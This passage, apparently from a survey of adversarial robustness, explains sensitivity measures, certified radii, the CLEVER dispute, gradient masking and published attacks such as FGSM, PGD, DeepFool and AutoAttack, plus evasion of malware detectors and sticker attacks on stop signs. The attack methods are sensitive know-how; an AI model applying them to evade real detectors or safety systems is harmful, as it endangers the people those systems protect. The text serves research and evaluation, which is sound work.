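Some networks have only local constants. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, contain self-attention layers, which weigh each part of an input against the others. Luo and colleagues report that standard self-attention has no finite global constant, because its steepness can grow without limit as the input grows. Researchers have derived bounds that hold within a ball of fixed radius and increase with the radius and the length of the input sequence.

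### Averages over the data

L measures worst-case sensitivity. The expected Jacobian norm, E‖J(X)‖, measures average sensitivity, where X is an input drawn at random from the data. In practice, one estimates it by averaging the norm over the images in a test set. The average describes ordinary inputs well but can hide one where a small perturbation has a large effect. If one model's Jacobian norm is 1 on 99 images and 101 on the hundredth, and another's is 2 on every image, both have a mean of 2. Yet a tiny perturbation of the hundredth image can move the first model's scores about 50 times as far as the second's.

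Sobol indices, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol, show which inputs are responsible for the variation. They divide the variance of the output among the inputs, usually on the assumption that the inputs vary independently. The first-order index of input i is

Sᵢ = Var( E[F(X) | Xᵢ] ) / Var( F(X) )

To find the numerator, one fixes Xᵢ, averages the output over all the other inputs, and measures how much this average varies as Xᵢ changes. The total index also counts the effects that input i has in combination with others:

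Tᵢ = E[ Var( F(X) | all inputs except Xᵢ ) ] / Var( F(X) )

The two indices can differ completely. Let F = X₁X₂, where each input is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability. If X₁ is fixed at either value, the average output is 0, so S₁ = 0. But if X₂ is fixed, X₁ alone determines the output, so T₁ = 1.

For the linear classifier, if all pixels vary independently and by the same amount, every index is 1/10,000. These small values do not measure how much the score falls when an attacker changes all 10,000 pixels together, each in the direction that lowers the score. The independence assumption is also a poor fit for photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Computing the indices for large inputs also takes many model evaluations. A standard sampling method needs N(d + 2) of them, or about 10 million for d = 10,000 and a sample size N of 1,000.

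### From sensitivity to a safe radius

A Lipschitz constant becomes a guarantee of robustness once one also knows the score. Suppose the sign of F(x) determines the class. A perturbation δ changes the score by at most L‖δ‖, and the class cannot change until the score has moved by at least |F(x)|. No perturbation smaller than the following radius can therefore change the class:

r = |F(x)| / L

With a score of 0.5, the linear classifier has a safe radius of 0.5/1 = 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.5/100 = 0.005 in ℓ∞. Both values are exact for this classifier, provided that every pixel is far enough from black and white to move by 0.005. Suppose every pixel with a positive weight is lowered by 0.005 and every pixel with a negative weight is raised by 0.005. Each change reduces the score by 0.00005, and the 10,000 changes together reduce it by 0.5, which brings the image to the decision boundary. The Euclidean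 length of this perturbation is √(10,000 × 0.005²) = 0.5. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, each pixel moves by little more than one level.

With several classes, the prediction changes when a rival's score overtakes the winner's. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, with ℓ2 measuring both input and output. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the winner's score by a and some rival's score by b. Then a² + b² is at most (L‖δ‖₂)². The gap between the two scores changes by a − b, and since (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) for any two numbers,

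|a − b| ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖₂.

The winner therefore stays ahead of every rival as long as

‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which the winner's score falls by as much as the rival's rises. If L = 1, a photograph with a margin of 0.3 has a safe radius of 0.3/1.41, or about 0.21. Luo and colleagues prove a version for other norms. When the ℓp norm measures both input and output, the factor is 2^(1−1/p), which equals 2 for ℓ∞.

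Brau and colleagues describe such a radius as a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. A small value may mean that the boundary is close, or only that the bound is loose. The linear classifier, for example, can be written with two scores, F for one class and a constant 0 for the other. L is still 1, and the margin and the distance to the boundary are still 0.5, but the formula now gives a radius of only 0.35. The radius is smaller because the formula allows for a rise in the other class's score, which is impossible for a constant. Bounding the difference between each pair of scores directly avoids this problem but requires a separate constant for each competing class. A local constant can also improve the result, but if it holds only within a distance R of the input, it can't be used to prove a radius larger than R.

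The formula also shows why a low L does not by itself make a model robust. Multiplying every score of the linear classifier by 10 changes several of the measures, but each image keeps its class, so the decision boundary does not move.

| Quantity for the example image | Original scores | Scores multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 5 |
| Expected Jacobian norm | 1 | 10 |
| L in ℓ2 | 1 | 10 |
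| L in ℓ∞ | 100 | 1,000 |
| Relative condition number | 100 | 100 |
| Sobol index of each pixel | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 |
| Safe radius in ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe radius in ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Comparing two models' Lipschitz constants is therefore meaningless without their margins. The condition number stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same positive constant, but it can change when a constant is added. Adding 100 to every score of a model with several classes leaves its predictions unchanged but makes its condition number much smaller, because the list of scores has a larger norm.

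A classifier's confidence is also a poor guide to its robustness. Classifiers often convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two classes whose scores differ by F gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−F)). Multiplying the scores by 10 can raise F from 0.5 to 5, and this probability from 62% to over 99%, but the safe radius stays the same. The draft ISO/IEC document on statistical methods includes the entropy of these probabilities among its examples, with lower entropy suggesting greater robustness. The same multiplication cuts the entropy from 0.96 bits to 0.06 without making the model more robust.

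### Estimating L for a network

The linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its L takes one line of arithmetic. A deep network passes its input through many layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and then applies a simple function to each result, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The layer can't stretch a perturbation by more than ‖W‖₂, the spectral norm of its matrix, because the ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. Multiplying the largest stretches of all the layers gives an upper bound for the network:

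L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_k‖₂

Power iteration estimates each norm with little computation. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by W and its transpose until the vector settles in the direction that W stretches most. Since the estimate approaches the norm from below, stopping too early can make the supposed upper bound too small.

The larger problem is that the product usually overestimates L. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4. But the second layer undoes the first, so the true constant of the pair is 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most.

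The error compounds with depth. Luo and colleagues describe an idealized case analyzed by Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in which layers are very wide and each stretches mainly one direction, independent of the other layers' directions. The product is then too large by a factor of about π for each pair of adjacent layers. In a ten-layer network, that would be π⁹, or nearly 30,000. Real layers are not independent, so this shows only how large the error might be. Many modern networks also contain residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input. If the layer has a constant of at most 1, the bound for the block is 2, and the bound for 50 such blocks in a row is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Dividing a margin by a bound that large guarantees robustness only to extremely small perturbations.

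Computing L exactly is difficult because every ReLU can be on or off. Take a network with one score and a single layer of n ReLUs. If wᵢ lists the input weights of the i-th ReLU and aᵢ is its output weight, the gradient is

s₁a₁w₁ + s₂a₂w₂ + … + sₙaₙwₙ,

where sᵢ is 1 if that ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. L is the length of the longest such vector that some input can produce. With 100 ReLUs there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, and turning on one more may lengthen or shorten the sum depending on which others are on. When the ReLUs can switch independently, the task has the same form as dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them, a famously hard problem. Luo and colleagues credit Virmaux and Scaman with the proof that computing L is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which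 nobody has found one. Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation. Their own method, LipMIP, finds exact constants for ReLU networks in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, but it is practical only for small networks.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives up exactness to avoid searching all the patterns. It relies on one property of the ReLU. If its input changes by u, its output changes by some v between 0 and u, so that

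v(v − u) ≤ 0.

LipSDP describes each ReLU only by an inequality of this kind. It then finds the smallest t for which these inequalities guarantee that the squared change in the output is at most t times the squared change in the input. This is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem for which reliable algorithms exist. √t is an upper bound on L because the real network always satisfies the inequalities. In the example of two layers that undo each other, with ReLUs between them, LipSDP gives the true value of 1, while the product gives 4. However, the computation required rises steeply with the size of the network.

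Other methods bound the local Lipschitz constant around one input. Fast-Lip, for example, identifies which ReLUs stay on and which stay off throughout a small ball around the input. Only the remaining ReLUs might switch, so the bound has to cover fewer possible gradients.

### The dispute over CLEVER

Sampling takes much less computation than any of these proofs. CLEVER, a method that Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published in 2018, picks many random points around an input. At each one, it computes the gradient of the difference between the top-scoring class's score and another class's score. The largest gradient norm in the sample is probably smaller than the largest in the whole region, so CLEVER fits an extreme value distribution to the sampled maxima and takes its upper limit as an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the gap between the scores by this estimate gives an estimated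 safe radius.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding every pixel to one of a fixed number of brightness levels:

h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255

The function ceil rounds up to the next whole number. Images that already use these brightness levels pass through unchanged, so the network classifies them as before. But the staircase function is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never falls on one. CLEVER therefore computes a gradient of zero at every sampled point and rates the network as perfectly robust.

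The same thing would happen if the staircase were placed in front of the linear classifier. Moving every pixel by two brightness levels, against the sign of its weight, would lower the score by 100 × 2/255, or about 0.78, which is enough to change the class of an image with a score of 0.5. CLEVER would still measure a gradient of zero.

CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a staircase has none. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very steep ramp, which makes the constant finite. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance of a sample landing on one as small as desired. For an image with 10,000 pixels and a sample of 1,000 points, the ramps would have to cover well under a ten-millionth of each step, which is easy to arrange. He adds that rounding in a digital computer makes every non-constant function a staircase, and that a network's own units can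 become so flat that the computer rounds their gradients to zero. The user gets no warning in either case. Such useless gradients are known as gradient masking, which also defeats many attacks.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER works on the raw scores, before any final function that might flatten them, and samples many points, so it is likely to escape a small region of misleading gradients. The paper accepts that layers without usable gradients, such as the staircase, remain a concern. Using raw scores and many samples makes accidental failures less likely, but the estimate is still not a guarantee. In a wide flat region, every sampled gradient can be misleading, and Goodfellow's narrow ramps show that this can happen even with a function within CLEVER's stated scope.

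Later assessments have largely accepted his distinction. Luo and colleagues regard CLEVER as fast and often close to the true local constant, but they do not treat its estimates as certificates. The draft ISO/IEC document recommends extreme-value estimates of this type only for comparing models, not for assessing one model on its own. Even a comparison is unreliable if one of the models masks its gradients.

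No method yet gives a tight, guaranteed bound on L for large networks with little computation. Luo and colleagues list the trade-off between tightness and scalability among the field's open challenges. Brau and colleagues point out that a better estimate of L doesn't move the decision boundary away from the data. They favour networks designed to have a known L and trained to have large margins.

### Too little sensitivity

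A model that gives every image the same scores has L = 0, and no perturbation can change its prediction, but it is useless. Less extreme models can also keep the same prediction when a change to the input alters the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance and tested for it with their altered digits.

A program built the images by taking a handwritten digit from the MNIST test set and searching for the most similar image of a different digit. It allowed small rotations and shifts, which don't change which digit a person sees. The program then made the original more like the image it had found. In a version that limited how many pixels could change, it divided the difference between the two images into clusters and tried adding only some of them to the original. In one case, changing just 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

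The researchers made 100 such images for each type of limit and showed them to a group of people. An alteration counted as a success only if at least 70% of the group agreed on a label different from the original. None of the unaltered images met this condition. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the images, and people who altered images by hand succeeded on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the rates rose to 37% and 88%. The version that limited how many pixels could change succeeded on 55%.

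These images were made without using a model, so the researchers could test many models against the same human labels. At the limit of 0.4, people still gave the original label to 63% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The model with guaranteed robustness agreed with people on 60% and 12% of the images, respectively, about what one would expect from a model that nearly always keeps its original answer. Across the models tested, more robust models disagreed with people more often. Even models trained to resist changes with a limit below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than models with no such training.

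The cause is that a perturbation's norm doesn't reliably match how much people see the image change. Suppose that changing an image of a 3 by 0.35 per pixel can turn it into a 5, while a different change of 0.5 leaves it clearly a 3. A model that is robust only up to 0.3 may misread the second image, but one that is robust up to 0.5 must misread the first, so no single budget prevents both errors. The same mismatch occurs in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 19, while random noise of the same norm left the bird in the picture.

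Tramèr and colleagues trace the fault partly to the data. Some features predict the label throughout a standard dataset and survive large perturbations, but do not determine the class in the wider task. A model that relies on such a feature can score well on the test set and still give the same answer after the digit itself has changed. The team suggests that adding suitably altered examples to the training data may reduce both kinds of error. They also expected the problem to appear on harder image tasks once researchers could train sufficiently robust models for them.

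## Adversarial examples as a search for the worst perturbation

A successful search for adversarial examples gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary, while a certificate gives a lower bound. If someone finds a perturbation of size 0.02 that changes the prediction, the boundary is at most 0.02 away, and anyone can check this by running the model on the altered input.

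### How researchers found adversarial examples

The first systematic searches came from computer security, where spammers and malware writers had long altered their messages and files to get past filters. Earlier research on evasion covered linear classifiers and a few related types. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, extended it to any classifier whose score has a gradient. In their set-up the score g(x) is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for the lowest score within a fixed distance:

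minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The search repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and returns to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. It continues past the decision boundary because the defender could adjust the threshold slightly and catch a file that had only just crossed.

Biggio and colleagues tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files, which took as input the counts of about 100 keywords that describe the objects in a file. The attack could only increase the counts, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one can corrupt the file. Each detector's threshold allowed it to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files. A linear support vector machine missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The search against this detector started with the keyword whose weight most helped the file pass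 as legitimate, raised its count to the permitted maximum, then moved on to the next. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had only 100 sample files and had to plan it on a substitute detector trained on them.

Earlier attacks on PDF detectors relied on rules of thumb. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits Biggio and colleagues with being the first to show that learning algorithms are vulnerable to optimization-based attacks.

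Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the subject from image recognition and introduced the name "adversarial examples". They expected a network that recognized objects well to ignore changes too small to see. To test this, they looked for the smallest perturbation δ that would make a network assign a photograph to a chosen wrong class l. Since they could not solve that problem exactly, they minimized

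c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l)

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the network gives class l a high probability, and c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts. They repeated the search with different values of c to find a small perturbation that still worked.

The search succeeded on every image tested, for every network studied. Making AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classify 64 photographs as "ostrich" took an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the usual 256 brightness levels. Simple linear classifiers of handwritten digits failed in the same way, and many of the altered images also caused errors in networks other than the one used to make them.

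### Two search problems

Biggio and colleagues fixed the size of the change and looked for the most damage, while Szegedy and colleagues fixed the damage and looked for the smallest change. Nearly all later attacks solve one of these two problems. With y for the correct class and L for the loss, they are:

- **Greatest loss within a budget:** maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- **Smallest perturbation:** minimize ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

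Solving the smallest-perturbation problem exactly would give the distance from x to the decision boundary, and therefore all the values of ε for which the model is ε-robust at x. The budget problem is posed for a single ε, which is all that measuring robust accuracy requires.

The loss is only a proxy for error. It is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Suppose one perturbation reduces p to 0.3 and gives seven other classes 0.1 each. The loss is 1.20, but the prediction is still correct. Another perturbation leaves p at 0.45 and gives one other class 0.55, which makes the prediction wrong with a loss of only 0.80. A search that maximizes cross-entropy would rank the first perturbation higher and could miss the error.

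### Three algorithms

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which attempts the budget problem in a single step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
2. Move every input value by ε, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative.

In a formula, δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

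For a two-class linear classifier, this is the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm. In the running example, it moves each pixel against the sign of its weight, so ε = 0.005 is just enough to bring the score of 0.5 down to the boundary, and any larger ε changes the class. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, though the digits were still readable.

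In a deep network the gradient changes as the input changes, so one large step can miss the worst perturbation. Suppose the loss depends mainly on one pixel, rises until that pixel's value has changed by 0.05, and then falls. With a budget of 0.1, the fast gradient sign method changes the pixel by the full 0.1 and overshoots the peak.

Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point within the budget.
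2. Move every input value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If any value has moved by more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit.
4. Repeat from step 2, computing a new gradient each time.

With α = 0.02, the pixel moves to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, then goes back and forth around the peak at 0.05. On the linear classifier, four steps of 0.002 with a budget of 0.008 reduce the score from 0.5 to −0.3. Further steps have no effect because every pixel is already at its limit.

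The loss of a deep network can have many peaks, and the search may stop at a low one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, examined how much this matters by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The searches ended at many different peaks, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations. Five images are a small sample, and the team acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

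DeepFool attempts the smallest-perturbation problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with the linear case, where the solution in the ℓ2 norm has an exact formula:

δ = −F(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the running example, the shortest perturbation in ℓ2 is −0.5w, which moves each pixel by 0.005 against the sign of its weight. The fast gradient sign method produces the same perturbation at ε = 0.005, but only because all the weights have the same size. If the weights differed in size, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation would move the pixels with larger weights further.

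For other classifiers DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly:

1. Replace the score by its linear approximation at the current point.
2. Move to the nearest point where this approximation is zero.
3. Repeat until the class changes, then lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary.

For the one-input score F(x) = x² − 1, with a starting point of x = 2, DeepFool moves toward the boundary at x = 1. The score at the start is 3 and the slope is 4, so the first step goes to 2 − 3/4 = 1.25. The next two steps reach 1.025 and about 1.0003, and enlarging the total change by 2% then moves the input across the boundary. With several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class at every step and moves toward the nearest one.

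DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but it can come much closer than a single gradient step. On GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. Measuring size in ℓ2 favours DeepFool, because the fast gradient sign method is designed for ℓ∞. Even so, someone who relied on the fast gradient sign method would have rated the same network about 25 times as robust.

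### Random and worst-case perturbations

Suppose each pixel in the running example moves by 0.005 in a random direction instead of against the sign of its weight. Each change raises or lowers the score by 0.00005, and most of the 10,000 changes cancel out. The total is typically 0.00005 × √10,000 = 0.005, a hundredth of the 0.5 that the directed perturbation produces. This ratio of 100 is the square root of the number of inputs. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of signs brings the image to the boundary.

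Larger random changes hardly help a tester find errors. If every pixel moves by 0.1 in a random direction, the score typically shifts by 0.1, and the chance that it falls by 0.5 is about 1 in 3.5 million. A tester who tried 100,000 such patterns would almost certainly find no error, although a directed perturbation one-twentieth as large reaches the decision boundary. Random changes would have to move each pixel by 0.5 to change the class even one time in six, and changes that large turn a mid-grey image into a random pattern of black and white.

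Trained networks show the same gap. Szegedy and colleagues tested a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units each. Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.065 made it misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of the images.

Fawzi and colleagues explain that the square root carries over to deep networks because the decision boundary close to an input is often nearly flat, like that of a linear classifier. They also examine intermediate cases, where an attacker can search only combinations of m randomly chosen directions. The smallest successful perturbation should be about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary, where d is the number of input values. In the running example, an attacker limited to 100 random directions out of 10,000 would need a perturbation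 about 10 times as long as the shortest one.

They tested this prediction on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each. When m was a hundredth of d, the predicted factor was 10, and the measured averages were between 10.4 and 11. An attacker restricted to 1% of the directions can therefore still succeed with a fairly small perturbation. These measurements did not include single random directions, but the paper shows one photograph, with √d of about 400, on which the random noise needed to change the class was plainly visible and the worst-case perturbation was not. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) later reported that similar formulas for random noise accurately predicted the behavior of deep image classifiers.

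Training on random noise does little to protect a model from adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit classifier on images in which every pixel had moved up or down by ε at random, and another on images with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. When attacked with the fast gradient sign method, the two classifiers had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

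### Why a failed search proves nothing

A directed search can also miss the worst perturbation, most often because the gradient it follows is useless. Biggio and colleagues had this problem in 2013, when their neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the support vector machines. The networks' scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so for many malicious files the search could not begin. The team then added a term to the objective that pulled each file toward known legitimate files, which moved the search out of the flat regions and let it evade the networks far more often.

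Multiplying all the weights in the running example by 1,000 makes it resist attack in the same way. The score of the image rises from 0.5 to 500. The decision boundary does not move, but the gradient of the cross-entropy loss now contains the factor 1/(1 + e⁵⁰⁰), or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent then leave the image unchanged, and the classifier seems perfectly robust.

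*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published defence with this fault. Nearly every entry of the network's gradient was zero, and projected gradient descent had little effect. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack much more effective.

Gradient masking has misled many researchers about their own defences. One early case was defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities. Existing attacks failed against it, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presented new attacks that succeeded and concluded that the defence had only limited value.

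In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the perturbation budgets that the defences' designers had set. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six and to 55% for the seventh.

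Athalye and colleagues used a different technique for each source of bad gradients:

- **Steps that have no useful gradient.** The attacker runs the model normally to get its output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This defeats the staircase function from Goodfellow's counterexample to CLEVER. Because the staircase hardly changes the image, the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing, which restores the gradient of the classifier behind it.
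- **Random changes to the input or the network.** One gradient may reflect only a single random draw, so the attacker averages over many.
- **Long chains of computation.** The gradient may shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain.

The same paper lists five warning signs of gradient masking:

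- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Each of these five behaviours is a sign that the search has failed. The absence of all five does little to show that it worked, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test. They argue that defences which inject random noise into a network can pass this test while still depending on masked gradients.

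### AutoAttack and the reliability of evaluations

Designers who test their own defences have to choose the attack, its step size and its loss, and a poor choice makes the defence look better. Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the budget and is halved whenever progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.
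- The same algorithm with a loss that divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so large scores can't mask its gradient.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients and therefore still works when they are masked.

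Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. The choice of loss mattered more than the automatic step size. Across 43 models, the automatic step size lowered average robust accuracy under the cross-entropy loss from 54.8% to 54.0%, and switching to the new loss lowered it to 48.5%.

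Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find more errors. If a model misclassifies 400 of 1,000 images under attack, its robust accuracy on the full set is at most 60%. If certificates cover 350 correctly classified images, it is also at least 35%. The model's robustness on the other 250 images remains unknown.

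Standard tests have not solved the problem. A 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" combined a network's internal results at several noisy image resolutions, and its designers reported that it withstood several leading attacks. Later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues showed that its randomness and method of combining results masked the gradients. Using attacks adapted to the defence, they cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

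In a 2025 position paper, Javier Rando and colleagues argued that weak evaluations had often held back progress even on small image perturbations, and that language models are harder still to evaluate. In 2026, Brau and colleagues described a cycle in which researchers show that a defence works against known attacks, and stronger or better-tuned attacks then weaken it. Robust accuracy measured only by attacks is therefore most credible when people other than the defence's designers have tried to break the defence with attacks designed for it.

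### Do small perturbations matter in practice?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that most papers on defences studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. Few real attackers have to start from a particular image and change it imperceptibly. A spammer can write a new message, and someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state what an attacker wants, knows and can do before choosing a limit on the perturbation.

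Biggio and colleagues had made a related point five years earlier. They wrote that the measure of distance should depend on the application and reflect the attacker's effort or costs, such as the number of words a spammer can change without losing the message. They applied this to PDF files by limiting the number of keywords an attacker could add.

Small norm bounds are still useful outside security. They make the question of a model's worst case precise, and a small perturbation usually leaves the correct answer for an input unchanged. Brau and colleagues use the word "attack" only for convenience and note that their analysis doesn't require intent. The critique is mainly of using this worst-case measurement to claim that a system is secure.

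Attacks on physical objects show how large that step is. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern computed from many views of the sign so that it would work at different distances and angles. A research classifier misclassified the stop sign as their chosen speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

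Stickers change a small part of an image by a large amount, so a limit on the change to each pixel does not cover them. In the running example, an attacker can reach the boundary by changing a patch of 100 mid-grey pixels, turning each one black if its weight is positive and white if its weight is negative. The patch covers 1% of the image, but the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.5, a hundred times that of the smallest directed perturbation.

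Other researchers soon questioned whether the sticker attack would work on a car. In 2017 Jiajun Lu and colleagues tested stop signs from an early version of the study on two standard object detectors, and neither was fooled. The original classifier had received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues responded with stickers designed for a detector, YOLOv2, which missed the stop sign in more than 85% of frames in the laboratory but only 63.5% outdoors.

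In a 2025 study, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested existing attacks against the traffic-sign recognition systems in production cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular systems, but most did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. Wang and colleagues identified one likely reason, which is that many commercial systems store a sign once they have detected it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attacker has to prevent detection throughout the car's approach.

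## Why small perturbations can have large effects

Researchers have attributed this sensitivity to the number of input values, the features that models learn, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about whether better training could solve the problem.

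### Many small changes that add up

In the running example, 10,000 changes of 0.005 are enough to use up the whole margin of 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the same arithmetic causes adversarial examples in deep networks. If a linear score has d weights of average size m, the worst perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of ε changes the score by

ε × m × d.

The total change in the score grows as the number of input values increases, even though the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays the same. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, changing each pixel by 0.005 would move the score by only 0.005.

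Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small perturbations can have large effects because deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier researchers had guessed that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. In their view, designers build networks from parts such as the ReLU that keep them nearly linear and so easy to train. They cited as evidence the fast gradient sign method, which is exact only for linear models but also works on deep ones. On a rescaled version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the method raised one network's error rate to 87% at ε = 0.1, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

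Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected in 2016 that the margin can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose each pixel in the running example becomes a block of four identical pixels, each with the old weight. The worst perturbation now changes the score four times as much, but the score also rises from 0.5 to 2, so reaching the boundary still takes a change of 0.005 per pixel. The classifier is fragile because its score is small compared with the sum of its absolute weights, which is 100 in the original version. With those weights, an image that scored 20 would have a safe radius of 0.2.

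Steep slopes, rather than linearity itself, make a model sensitive to small perturbations. In 2019, Chongli Qin and colleagues trained networks to be more nearly linear around each example, and the networks became more robust. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, but Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a deep network can in principle be flat around each training image and change only in between. Ordinary training does not require this.

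### Features that predict well but break easily

Tanay and Griffin suggested that training tilts the decision boundary toward directions in which the data hardly vary, because even these directions can help separate the classes slightly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that a classifier could achieve high accuracy using only the parts of images that account for a tiny share of the variance, which is evidence that such directions carry a lot of information. Because the natural variation in those directions is small, a small perturbation can match it and erase or reverse the information the classifier relies on there.

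Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had made a similar claim in 2019. They defined a feature as any function that computes a number from the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget. Their claim was that image datasets contain many useful features that are not robust, and that adversarial examples work by changing them. They tested it as follows:

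1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a different class, for example "frog".
2. Perturb the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a frog.
3. Label the result "frog", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network only on images made in this way.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

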